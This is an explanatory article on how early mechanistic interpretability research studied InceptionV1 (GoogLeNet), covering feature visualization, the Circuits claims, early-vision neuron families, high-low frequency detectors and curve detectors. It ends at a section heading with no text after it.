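# InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) as the test model of early mechanistic interpretability

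## Why researchers settled on InceptionV1, 2014 to 2020

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a neural network that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into categories. Between 2017 and 2021, a group around Chris Olah, first at Google and then at OpenAI, studied it one neuron at a time. Nick Cammarata joined the work at OpenAI and did much of the detailed analysis. The group wanted to reverse engineer the network by finding out what each part detects and how the learned numbers connecting the parts make it do so. This kind of research is now called mechanistic interpretability, and InceptionV1 was its first large test case.

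### The network

Google built the network for the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which programs label photographs. The 2014 entrants trained on about 1.2 million images, each with one of 1,000 labels. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reported that the winning entry's five best guesses missed the correct label for 6.67 percent of the test images. The team achieved this by averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. One network with one crop missed 10.07 percent. Interpretability researchers study a single network of this kind.

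InceptionV1 takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer passes a small window over this grid. At every position, it multiplies the numbers inside the window by the same set of *weights*, learned in training, and adds up the products. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces any negative sum with zero. Each set of weights produces one map, called a *channel*, which records how strongly a pattern occurs at each place in the image. A layer has dozens or hundreds of channels, and the next layer takes all of them as its input. Since a channel uses the same weights at every position, researchers usually treat the whole channel as one neuron, or unit.

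The first three convolutional layers of InceptionV1 (conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2) are of this plain kind. Nine "Inception modules" follow: mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. A final layer turns their output into scores for the 1,000 labels. Researchers identify a neuron by its layer and number, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 of mixed3b.

An Inception module runs four branches side by side on the same input and stacks their outputs. Three of the branches are convolutions with windows of different sizes, and the fourth is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the network to process an image at several scales at once and then combine the results. The branches of mixed3a, which receives 192 channels, have these sizes:

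| Branch | Channels in the 1×1 bottleneck | Main operation | Output channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | none | 1×1 convolution | 64 |
| 3×3 | 96 | 3×3 convolution | 128 |
| 5×5 | 16 | 5×5 convolution | 32 |
| Pooling | none | max pooling, then 1×1 convolution | 32 |

The bottlenecks exist to save computation. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at a single position, so it can reduce many channels to few. A direct 5×5 convolution from 192 channels to 32 would need 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. Reducing the 192 channels to 16 first takes 3,072 weights, and the 5×5 convolution then takes 12,800, for a total of about a tenth as many. The whole design is similarly efficient. The network has about 6.8 million weights, which Szegedy and colleagues put at one twelfth of the number in the network that had won the contest two years before. They designed it for efficiency and accuracy and did not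 aim to make its neurons interpretable.

Published counts of those neurons disagree. Olah put the number at about 10,000 in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, while Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel put it at roughly 7,000 in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The counts probably differ because they include different channels. The architecture that Szegedy and colleagues published has 5,808 channels at the outputs of its convolutional layers and modules. Adding the bottleneck channels inside the modules gives 7,280, which is close to the lower count. During training, Google also attached two small side classifiers to the middle of the network to strengthen the learning signal there. Their hidden units would bring the total to 9,584, which may explain Olah's figure, though he gave no breakdown.

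### From DeepDream to single neurons

In 2015 Alex Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka published the work behind DeepDream, a program that alters a picture to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of Google's network already responds to. The results were psychedelic, and Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recalled in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post on Google's research blog, that the code "grew into a small art movement". DeepDream was less useful as science, because a layer's response mixes hundreds of neurons and the picture shows little about any one of them.

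*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applied the same idea to individual neurons. It appeared in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal with interactive figures, and its appendix showed an image for every channel in GoogLeNet. Olah and his colleagues traced the core idea to work from 2009, but their article turned it into a dependable procedure.

The method starts with an objective, a number to maximize. For most of their images, the authors chose the activation of one channel over all positions. They started with an image of random noise, ran it through the network, and computed the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each part of the image would raise the objective. They then changed the image slightly in that direction and repeated the step, 2,560 times in the standard recipe. This process is called gradient ascent. Unlike in training, the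 weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

Optimizing an image to activate a neuron, with no other constraint, produces fine, meaningless speckle that makes the neuron fire strongly but looks like nothing in any photograph. Researchers did not fully understand why, but they attributed it partly to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The method therefore needs a regularizer, which pushes the image towards looking natural, and each kind has a drawback. Blurring the image at every step removes the speckle but also weakens real edges. Using a second network trained to model photographs gives the most realistic pictures, but then nobody can tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network.

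"Feature Visualization" relies mostly on random transformations. Before each step it pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. This disrupts speckle that works only at one exact alignment, but a curve or an eye survives it. The method also applies the gradient to the strengths of waves of different fineness (a Fourier representation) instead of to raw pixels. The waves are scaled to have equal energy, and the usual correlations between colours are removed. This makes large, smooth structures as easy to change as fine detail. It produced better pictures in less time, although the paper leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different result.

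One more ingredient deals with neurons that respond to several things. A single optimized image shows one strong stimulus and can mislead. The remedy is to optimize several images together and penalize them for resembling one another:

total = sum of the neuron's activations − λ × sum of the similarities between pairs of images

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their Gram matrices. An image's Gram matrix is a table of how strongly each pair of channels fires at the same positions, so it records which patterns occur together but not where in the image they occur.

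Neuron 143 of mixed4a shows why a diverse set of images is useful. Its single image had eyes and downward curves, which could have suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which pointed to fur texture. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, the penalty that makes the images differ can also introduce stray objects, such as eyes.

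Researchers optimized images, rather than only collecting photographs that make a neuron fire, because a photograph usually contains many things besides the one the neuron responds to. In an example from Zimmermann and colleagues, the photographs for a neuron that responds to feathers would show birds, including their beaks and claws and the sky. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation, which gives a causal link that photographs lack. Photographs, however, show how the neuron behaves on real input, including at middling levels of activation. Olah's group used both and had good reason to, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that photographs helped human raters more than optimized images did.

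### Tools for a whole network

Once the group had a picture for every neuron, they could use those pictures to describe how the network processed a particular photograph. In the *Distill* article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) represented each active neuron by its picture instead of its index number, so readers saw images of floppy ears, snouts and fur. They also estimated each neuron's influence on a label by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the label's score rises with that activation. A reader could then see that a floppy-ear detector had fired on a photograph of a Labrador, along with an estimate of how much it had raised the score for that label.

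Lucid, the software library behind these articles, came out at about the same time. Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert wrote most of it. It included notebooks that ran in a web browser and ready-made images of GoogLeNet's channels. The images saved each new user a few hours of computing on a graphics processor.

OpenAI and Google researchers jointly introduced activation atlases in 2019. An activation atlas is a map of the combinations in which neurons fire. To make one, the researchers collected hundreds of thousands of examples of these combinations, visualized them and arranged the resulting images on a map. OpenAI reported that one atlas showed how the network distinguishes a wok from a frying pan. Noodles counted as evidence for a wok, and adding them to the corner of an image fooled the network 45 percent of the time.

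In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope (InfoQ, 2020), a website with precomputed visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers). Each neuron has its own web address. If a researcher believes that neuron 4c:447 detects cars and draws on a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237, others can open those three pages and judge the claim for themselves. According to OpenAI's *Microscope* announcement, the website cut the time needed to examine a neuron from minutes to seconds, and this speed led to the discovery of unexpected neurons.

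Some of this software is now out of date. Lucid never moved to version 2 of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, and relied on volunteers for maintenance. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists its repository as archived and last changed in February 2023. Lucent, a version of Lucid for the PyTorch framework, recreates some of its notebooks. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope is still online, and others have built their own InceptionV1 browsers. Youngjin Shin's playground *Feature Visualization* covers more than 1,500 units, and a browser on the Hugging Face site is designed to show each neuron's optimized image beside ten ImageNet photographs.

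### Reasons for the choice

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues said they worked on GoogLeNet because "its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful". They did not know why and hoped that finding out would help people design more interpretable networks. The remark also appears in a notebook for Lucid, with the added comment "We don't know why this is".

The group had looked at photographs across the whole range of each neuron's activation and had used the diversity term to search for other stimuli. But in 2018 it published no measurement comparing GoogLeNet with other networks to support the claim that GoogLeNet's neurons were "unusually" meaningful. Five years later, Zimmermann and colleagues tested eight other networks and found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The differences were mostly small, though, and researchers had tuned the standard visualization settings on GoogLeNet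 itself. A group that picks a network because its neurons look meaningful will also tend to find meaningful neurons in it, and may not find them as often in networks picked for other reasons.

The group also knew of exceptions within GoogLeNet. Neuron 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and the fronts of cars, which share no visible property. The researchers called such neurons *polysemantic* and, as early as 2017, took them as a sign that single neurons might be the wrong unit of analysis.

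InceptionV1 was also small enough to be practical to study. Examining its ten thousand neurons is a lot of work, but a team could do it, and the first five layers have only 1,056 neurons in total. Outsiders could also afford to check the results. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit of the network with human raters would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars.

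Researchers probably stayed with InceptionV1 less for its tools than for what they had learned about its neurons. Lucid had ready-made images for GoogLeNet, but from version 0.3 it offered the same interface to 27 vision networks, so researchers could have chosen another. Their knowledge of InceptionV1 was harder to transfer. Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018. Gabriel Goh then worked out the mechanisms of several neurons, Cammarata extended the analysis to larger circuits, and Schubert studied one unfamiliar family of early neurons in detail. By the time of the 2020 talk, the group understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well", in Olah's words, including some 80 percent of those in the early layers. In the talk, Olah challenged the field to understand one network fully and called InceptionV1 "the obvious target given our investment". Each neuron the group explained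 made the neurons connected to it easier to explain, so the group had a growing reason to stay with InceptionV1 rather than start again on another network.

### Why the exact copy matters

An address such as 3b:379 means something only for one set of weights. If the same architecture is trained again, neuron 379 will generally detect something else. Several versions of InceptionV1 are in circulation, and OpenAI joked in the Microscope announcement about having to ask which of the five was under discussion. Olah's group studied the original model, which Google trained before batch normalization became standard. Batch normalization keeps each channel's activations in a steady range, which makes deep networks much easier to train. Later versions that use it have different weights, so a finding about a neuron in the original does not carry over to the neuron with the same number in those versions.

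Even a copy with the right weights can behave differently from the original. InceptionV1 contains a step called local response normalization, which divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels at the same position. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, compared Lucent's PyTorch copy with the TensorFlow original and found that the conversion had introduced small differences in the code for this step. These significantly changed the model's behaviour, since every later layer receives its input through the altered step. Gorton corrected the copy before using it and submitted the fix to Lucent. Studies that ran on the uncorrected version examined a somewhat different network from the one in the *Distill* articles, and a failure to reproduce a result there would be hard to interpret.

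### The three claims of *Zoom In*

In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues compared their position to that of early biologists with microscopes and proposed three claims, which they called speculative. They noted that Theodor Schwann had also made three claims, about cells, in 1839, and that his third was badly wrong.

Their first claim is that *features* are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Formally, it is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, though in practice the authors often treated single neurons as features. Many researchers doubted the claim. Some held that image classifiers respond mainly to texture, and that neurons that seem to represent objects only correlate with them.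 The authors responded with detailed case studies, especially of neurons that detect curves.

The second claim concerns *circuits*, sets of features together with the weights that connect them. A positive weight means that one feature excites the next, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the next. Suppose one neuron detects wheels and another detects windows. If a third neuron has strong positive weights from the wheel neuron in the lower part of its receptive field and from the window neuron in the upper part, a researcher could infer that it detects cars. Researchers can test this interpretation, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Because InceptionV1 has bottlenecks, researchers calculated a single weight between two neurons by multiplying the 1×1 weights by the 3×3 or 5×5 weights that follow, which ignores the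 ReLU in between.

Polysemantic neurons threaten both claims. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and no one can read them separately. The researchers suspected that networks spread features across shared neurons to represent more features than they have neurons, and they called this *superposition*. They hoped someone would find a way to separate the features.

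*Universality*, the third claim, holds that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues had the least evidence for this claim and described it as anecdotal. They had found a couple of low-level features that recurred in several other architectures and in networks trained on photographs of places. The claim matters because it determines how much the study of InceptionV1 can teach researchers about other networks. If it holds in a strong form, they could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it to recognize features in each new network. If it mostly fails, they would do better to study the few networks that matter most to society and hope that those networks stop changing every year.

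*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of short *Distill* articles with commentary from outside experts. The thread also had an open discussion channel, with more than 300 members by the time of Olah's talk. The group planned to explain each neuron in InceptionV1 and its connections. They started with the layers nearest the input, where a circuit is only a few layers deep and each explanation can build on the layer before it.

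## The first five layers and the high-low frequency detectors, 2020 to 2021

In 2020 the group published a catalogue of these layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, in *Distill*. The group called the layers "early vision" and sorted their neurons into families. A family is a set of neurons in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as one shape at a dozen angles. The catalogue covers 1,056 neurons, which matches the sum of the layer widths that Szegedy and colleagues published.

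| Layer | Neurons | Operation | Typical families |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 convolution | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 convolution | complex Gabors, colour contrast |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 convolution | lines, tiny curves, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Inception module | small circles, triangles, black and white, high-low frequency |
| mixed3b | 480 | Inception module | object boundaries, fur, small heads |
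| Total | 1,056 | | |

### From edges to small heads

Each neuron in conv2d0 takes input from a 7-by-7-pixel window. Most of these neurons are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors; the newsletter Dynamically Typed put the share at 85 percent, or about 54 of the layer's 64 neurons. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its border. It responds strongly where the image has an edge or stripes at the same angle. *Filter Banks*, a chapter of an MIT vision textbook, shows how such filters pick out vertical edges in a photograph of a zebra. A colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side of its window and roughly the opposite hue on the other.

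Every vision network the group had looked at has mostly these two kinds of neuron in its first layer, but in InceptionV1 they are unusually messy. The group guessed that this was because the gradient had reached the earliest layers only weakly during training. Google trained the network before batch normalization and Adam (a training method that adapts the step size for each weight) were in common use, and Szegedy and colleagues had worried about passing gradients back through 22 layers. A later version of InceptionV1 that does use batch normalization gives the guess some support. Its first-layer weights are cleaner, so Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) printed them in place of the original's in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. This one comparison cannot settle the cause, since the two versions may differ in other ways.

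Each conv2d1 neuron combines the outputs of conv2d0 neurons at a single position, so one weight connects each conv2d0 neuron to each conv2d1 neuron. The most important new family is the *complex Gabor*, which responds to an edge at a given angle regardless of which side is dark. This is possible because the Gabor filters of conv2d0 almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other.

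A toy filter shows the arithmetic. Suppose it covers four pixels in a row, with weights −1, −1, +1 and +1. Dark pixels have the value 0.2 and bright ones 0.8. An edge with the dark side on the left gives x = −0.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.2. The reversed edge gives x = −1.2, which the ReLU turns into zero, so this filter alone misses it. The negative filter computes −x, and therefore gives 0 for the first edge and 1.2 for the reversed one. A neuron that adds the two outputs with equal weight computes

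ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

and responds with 1.2 to both edges. An evenly grey patch gives zero in every case. The trained network only approximates this sum, since its weights are not exactly equal.

The pairing also makes the neuron less sensitive to the exact position of the edge. If a striped pattern slides across a filter with stripes of the same width, x rises and falls like a cosine. After the ReLU, a single filter outputs zero for half of each cycle, while the pair outputs zero at only two points. A complex Gabor also receives input from other filters at similar angles, which can be active at those two points. The max pooling between the layers adds some tolerance too.

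The name comes from neuroscience, where "complex cells" in the visual cortex respond to an edge at a given angle over a range of positions, while "simple cells" respond only when it is in one exact place. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena (2018) used the two kinds of cell as a toy example to argue for optimizing a varied batch of images for each neuron.

In conv2d2, a 3×3 convolution arranges these edges in space, and the first hints of shape appear. About a quarter of its 192 neurons respond best to a single longer line. Others respond to tiny curves, corners or lines that spread out from a point, and one responds to a very small circle. The circle and diverging-lines neurons show how much the arrangement matters. Both combine complex Gabors around a centre, but the circle neuron gives more weight to edges at right angles to the line from the centre, while the diverging-lines neuron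 gives more weight to edges that run along it. The shape neurons are still crude and fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shape. The layer also has many texture neurons, which respond to hatching and to fine or coarse patterns.

The features become more varied in mixed3a, where the group described several circuits in detail. One neuron detects the absence of colour. Nearly all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it roughly computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). The group suggested that this helps to recognize greyscale photographs, which may be more common under some ImageNet labels than others. Small-circle and eye detectors combine early curves with the previous layer's circle neuron. Triangle detectors combine lines, but the next layer often seems to use them to detect multiple edges, or to detect convex outlines together with many other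 neurons. Naming a neuron after its picture can therefore suggest a more specific role than the neuron has in the network.

The 480 neurons in mixed3b include both low-level features and ones that hardly seem to belong in such an early layer. Some still simply detect one colour surrounded by another. Others detect spirals, S-shapes and larger circles, which the layer builds from curves, and there are crude detectors for very small heads. Oriented fur detectors respond where fur parts, like the parting in a person's hair. They combine simpler fur neurons from mixed3a, arranged so that their directions converge. The group thought this circuit probably exists because ImageNet contains so many dogs. Boundary detectors combine several kinds of evidence that one object has ended and another begun, although at first they look like more edge detectors.

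### How the group sorted the neurons

The catalogue grew out of Olah's project of spending at least a little time on every neuron in the network. For each one, the group looked at the optimized image and at photographs that made it fire, then studied how the previous layer produced it and how the next layer used it. Many neurons got a few minutes of attention, while a few later became the subject of whole articles.

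The group described the families as ad hoc groupings that people had made to help one another navigate the neurons. It suspected that some were "real", but it called many others "categories of convenience" or had little confidence in them. It left open whether a better scheme exists and why features come in families. The sorting worked worst in mixed3b, where many neurons have no simple low-level description and are not yet specific to any object. Some seem to be a step toward detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things.

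An automatic alternative, Network Dissection, labels each neuron with the concept that best matches its activity on a set of annotated images. This removes human judgement from the matching but limits the labels to concepts in the annotations. In mixed3b, it often matched a neuron weakly to some object when the photographs suggested a curve or a boundary. It matched neuron 3b:372 best with cats, while Olah's group thought the neuron detected whiskers pointing left. The group's label is more informative if it is right, but it depends on how a few people interpreted pictures and weights, and the group did not check it against independent raters.

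In 2024, Gorton returned to the five layers in the catalogue with a tool for separating features that share neurons. Longon (2025) still cited the catalogue in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* when calling InceptionV1 the most thoroughly studied network of its kind.

### Weights across a bottleneck

In the 3×3 and 5×5 branches of an Inception module, the signal passes through a bottleneck, so no single weight connects a neuron in mixed3a or mixed3b to a neuron in the layer before. The group had to account for this to describe how one neuron depends on the other. The bottleneck channels are poor intermediate steps in an explanation because they compress so much information that they are often polysemantic.

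The group's *expanded weights* skip these channels by multiplying the weights on either side of them. If A(i, k) is the weight from earlier neuron i to bottleneck channel k, and B(p, k, j) is the weight from that channel at position p to later neuron j, the expanded weight is

V(p, i, j) = Σₖ A(i, k) × B(p, k, j)

For the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, this produces the full table of 153,600 weights that the bottleneck was meant to avoid. A person can then look at the 5×5 grid of weights between each pair of neurons.

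The formula would be exact if there were no ReLU at the bottleneck. Suppose an earlier neuron has weight +1 to one bottleneck channel and −1 to another, and both channels have weight +2 to the later neuron. The expanded weight is 2 − 2 = 0, as if the two neurons were unconnected. But when the earlier neuron fires with strength 1 and nothing else is active, the first channel passes on 1, the ReLU sets the second to 0, and the later neuron receives 2.

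The same method can also link neurons in non-adjacent layers. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, computed expanded weights by taking gradients through the network after ignoring each non-linear step or replacing it with the closest linear one. Their example is 3b:208, whose strongest inputs are five neurons that detect black and white next to colour. Its function is not obvious from these inputs individually, but the expanded weights from conv2d2 show that the inputs together detect a lack of colour in the centre of the window.

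### Fifteen neurons nobody expected

The *high-low frequency detectors* of mixed3a were a harder test of these methods. Frequency here means how finely an image's brightness varies from place to place. Grass in sharp focus has high frequency, and a blurred background or a clear sky has low frequency. The group found fifteen neurons, about 6 percent of the layer, that seem to detect high frequency on one side of their window and low frequency on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) then examined the family in detail.

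The optimized images all have fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. For 3a:136, the researchers also optimized a varied batch of images, which would probably have revealed a second, unrelated stimulus if the unit responded to one. The contrast in frequency appeared in every image.

The ImageNet crops that activated the same neuron most strongly often show a detailed object in focus against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. The neuron also fired for the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark. In photographs, an object's outline and a change of frequency tend to fall in the same place, but in these last two cases the neuron responded to a change of frequency where no object ended.

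The researchers then made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the pattern and, separately, varied the ratio between the two frequencies to see whether a neuron's preferred angle stayed the same at different ratios. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the family covered the full 360 degrees. This is the most controlled of the three experiments because only the chosen properties change. It is also the narrowest, because images built around a hypothesis test only the predicted response. The photographs and the varied batch are better evidence of what else a neuron responds to.

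In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had listed seven kinds of argument for their curve detectors and expected all seven to work for high-low frequency detectors too. Schubert and colleagues reported five, including how the neurons are built and how they are used. They did not rotate real photographs to see whether one detector takes over from another, or rebuild the circuit with hand-set weights.

### Construction from two textures

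Mixed3a could build an oriented detector of this kind in two ways. The previous layer might already contain smaller oriented detectors, which mixed3a would join into larger ones. Or the previous layer might contain only neurons for fine and coarse texture with no preferred direction, and mixed3a would create the direction by arranging them in space.

The expanded weights suggest that the placement of the inputs matters. For 3a:110, most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 fall into two clusters, one of neurons for generally fine textures and one of neurons for generally coarse textures. Neurons in one cluster excite 3a:110 on the left and inhibit it on the right, and neurons in the other do the opposite. The other high-low frequency detectors have the same two clusters, with the pattern rotated to a different angle in each.

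To check that they had not simply imagined the clusters, the researchers used *non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF), a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few components. In the one-sided version, each neuron's share in a component must be zero or positive, while the component's spatial pattern may have either sign. With two components, the weight from conv2d2 neuron i to detector j at position p becomes

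V(p, i, j) ≈ S_HF(p, j) × h(i) + S_LF(p, j) × l(i), with h(i) ≥ 0 and l(i) ≥ 0

Here h and l record how much each neuron belongs to the high-frequency (HF) and low-frequency (LF) factor. The same h and l serve every detector, and only the spatial patterns S_HF and S_LF change. The published loadings for conv2d2 are

HF ≈ 0.93 a₁ + 0.73 a₂ + 0.66 a₃ + 0.59 a₄ + 0.55 a₅

LF ≈ 0.44 b₁ + 0.41 b₂ + 0.38 b₃ + 0.36 b₄ + 0.34 b₅

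where each a or b is the activation of one conv2d2 neuron. The larger numbers in the first line do not mean that high frequency matters more, because doubling a factor's loadings and halving its spatial pattern leaves the product unchanged. The decline within each line is more informative. The fifth high-frequency neuron has about 59 percent of the loading of the first, against 77 percent for low frequency, so the low-frequency factor is spread more evenly over its neurons. A factorization back to conv2d1 gave a similar pair of factors.

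The spatial patterns are nearly mirror images. Where the high-frequency factor excites a detector, the low-frequency factor inhibits it, and the other way round. A simplified detector for fine texture on the left therefore computes

ReLU[(HF − LF) on the left + (LF − HF) on the right]

With fine texture on the left (HF = 1, LF = 0) and a smooth area on the right (HF = 0, LF = 1), the result is 1 + 1 = 2. If fine texture fills the whole window, the two halves cancel and the result is 0. Swapping the sides gives −2, which the ReLU also turns into 0. The detector therefore responds to a change in texture in a particular direction, and rotating the spatial pattern produces the rest of the family. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used this circuit as their simplest example of *equivariance*, meaning that rotating the image has the same effect as switching from one neuron in the family to another.

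NMF with two components always returns two factors, so the researchers needed to test the factors separately. They made images with a single frequency throughout and varied the wavelength and angle. The factors' responses depended mostly on frequency and hardly on angle, with one factor responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. This is good evidence that the factors represent frequency in general rather than one particular texture.

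The fit is not perfect. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colours appear on the textured side of the optimized images. One input to 3a:70, neuron 181 of conv2d2, is itself directional because it detects a contrast between textures. If 3a:70 used that direction, the weights between the two neurons should form a positive stripe down the middle. They instead follow the pattern of the high-frequency factor, so 3a:70 seems to use neuron 181 mainly as a detector of fine texture. Schubert and colleagues also noted that the bottleneck may have helped make the factors so clean.

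### Use in boundary detection

Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Eight of the top twenty help to detect boundaries, the most common use. The others include neurons for bumps, for curve-like shapes and for textures with a distinct centre. The ranking measures connection strength, and the researchers did not test how much worse the boundary neurons would perform with the fifteen detectors switched off.

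Neuron 3b:345 detects vertical boundaries by combining several kinds of evidence. It is excited by edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines, and high-low frequency detectors that respond to a change across a vertical line. Detectors for fine texture on the left excite it about as much as those for fine texture on the right, which makes sense because an object in focus can lie on either side of its outline. The complex Gabor likewise adds two opposite cases to remove the difference between them. In 3b:314, a double boundary detector, negative weights from high-low frequency detectors at some angles mark places where the object should continue without a break.

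Adding opposite cases also causes a clear failure of expanded weights. Neuron 89 of conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low detectors that feed 3b:345. At any given place, it excites detectors of one direction and inhibits those of the other. Since 3b:345 adds both, the products cancel. Voss and colleagues pointed out that this makes fine texture two layers back appear to hardly affect the boundary neuron, when it can excite or inhibit it depending on the rest of the image. NMF also has trouble here because it puts both directions into one component. Voss and colleagues suggested computing the gradient for particular images instead, or the largest gradient that any image could produce. Both methods recover a connection that is lost in averaging, but they give a less simple description.

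### The value of a surprise

Curve detectors were easier to accept. Neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals, and it is easy to guess how a network would build a curve from edges. For the same reasons, they are weaker evidence for the method. A researcher who expects curves may see them in an ambiguous picture and then find weights that seem to fit. If the group had explained only such features, a critic could fairly say that the method works only when people already know the answer.

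Nobody in the group had the idea of a high-low frequency detector before finding it in the network, and *Zoom In* acknowledges that these neurons were confusing at first. The idea led to predictions that could have failed, about artificial images and about which earlier neurons would appear on which side. It also explained the connections to boundary neurons in the next layer. High-low frequency detectors therefore provide a better test than curve detectors can, although they are only one family, and the group chose to write about them after finding an explanation.

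A few months before *Zoom In* appeared, *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) had described similar "blur-contrast boundary" units in AlexNet, an older network. Entezari and Bair started from blurred shapes designed for experiments on monkeys and used a different visualization method. Their result makes the finding by Olah's group somewhat less novel, but it also makes it less likely that the group had read a pattern into the pictures.

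## Curve detectors, from single neurons to one continuous feature, 2020 to 2026

Cammarata and the rest of the group expected to spend a week on the curve detectors of mixed3b but spent months. They concentrated on ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. They hoped to persuade sceptics who accepted that networks detect edges but doubted that neurons detect anything more meaningful. Curves suited this purpose because they are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw by computer.

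### Four claims about ten neurons

In 2020 the group made four separate claims, because people who argue about whether a neuron "detects curves" often mean different things.

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves themselves make the neurons fire, not something that merely occurs alongside curves | Optimized images and attribution |
| Generality | The neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Artificial curves |
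| Purity | The neurons have no meaningful second function | Hand-labelled photographs |
| Family | Together the neurons cover every orientation | Rotated photographs |

Every image that the group optimized for these neurons contained a curve, even when a penalty pushed the images to differ from one another. The images also had short lines at right angles to the curve, an effect the group called "combing". The group did not settle on an explanation for it. The network may have learned to respond to these lines because wheels and clock faces have them, or combing may be a side effect of how earlier layers separate a line from a repeating texture.

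The group also studied how neuron 3b:379 responds to ordinary photographs. Its input before the ReLU averages about −200, and the neuron fires in only 11 percent of cases. Responses become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. The strongest come from photographs with clean curves at the preferred angle, and weaker ones come from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Most images with values near zero show straight lines or no arc. Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle produce the most negative values, suppressing the neuron more than images without a curve do.

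Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, so it might detect clocks. To test this, the group multiplied the activation of each mixed3a neuron by its weight to 3b:379, a simple form of *attribution*, and then optimized images to excite the same mixed3a neurons in the same places. The images showed curves, which suggests that 3b:379 responds to the clock's rim rather than the whole clock. However, the images show what the mixed3a neurons usually respond to, so a curve would appear even if a mixed3a curve neuron had fired on something other than a curve.

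### Most labelled curves barely excite the neuron

To test how purely 3b:379 responds to curves, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and "opposing" curves, which differed from the neuron's preferred angle by more than 45 degrees. Strong responses came almost entirely from curves, but the neuron also fired for many images that he had labelled as something else. Attribution suggested that many of these contained faint curves, which Cammarata had found hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after hundreds of images.

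The sample contained a fixed number of images from each range of activation, which hides how rare strong responses are. When the group weighted the labels by how often each activation occurs in ImageNet, most of the images labelled as curves were ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, which seems to count against calling it a curve detector.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 900,000 images barely excite the neuron and 1,000 excite it strongly. If Cammarata labelled 1 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the second as curves, the first group would contain 9,000 labelled curves and the second 950. About 90 percent of the labelled curves would then barely excite the neuron, even though almost every strong response came from a curve. A 1 percent labelling error rate could account for all 9,000.

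The group's reply was to weight each activation by its strength as well as its frequency:

contribution to expected value = activation × probability of that activation

When each image is weighted by how strongly the neuron responds to it, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the neuron's output. The group attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

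This is a reasonable measure of what the neuron passes on to later layers, but it doesn't resolve the original difficulty, because a neuron could score well on it and still miss most of the curves in ImageNet. The 55 percent figure also depends on one person's labels for one neuron. It shows that curves are the main cause of the neuron's output, but the group only partly explained the other 45 percent.

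### Turning photographs and drawing curves

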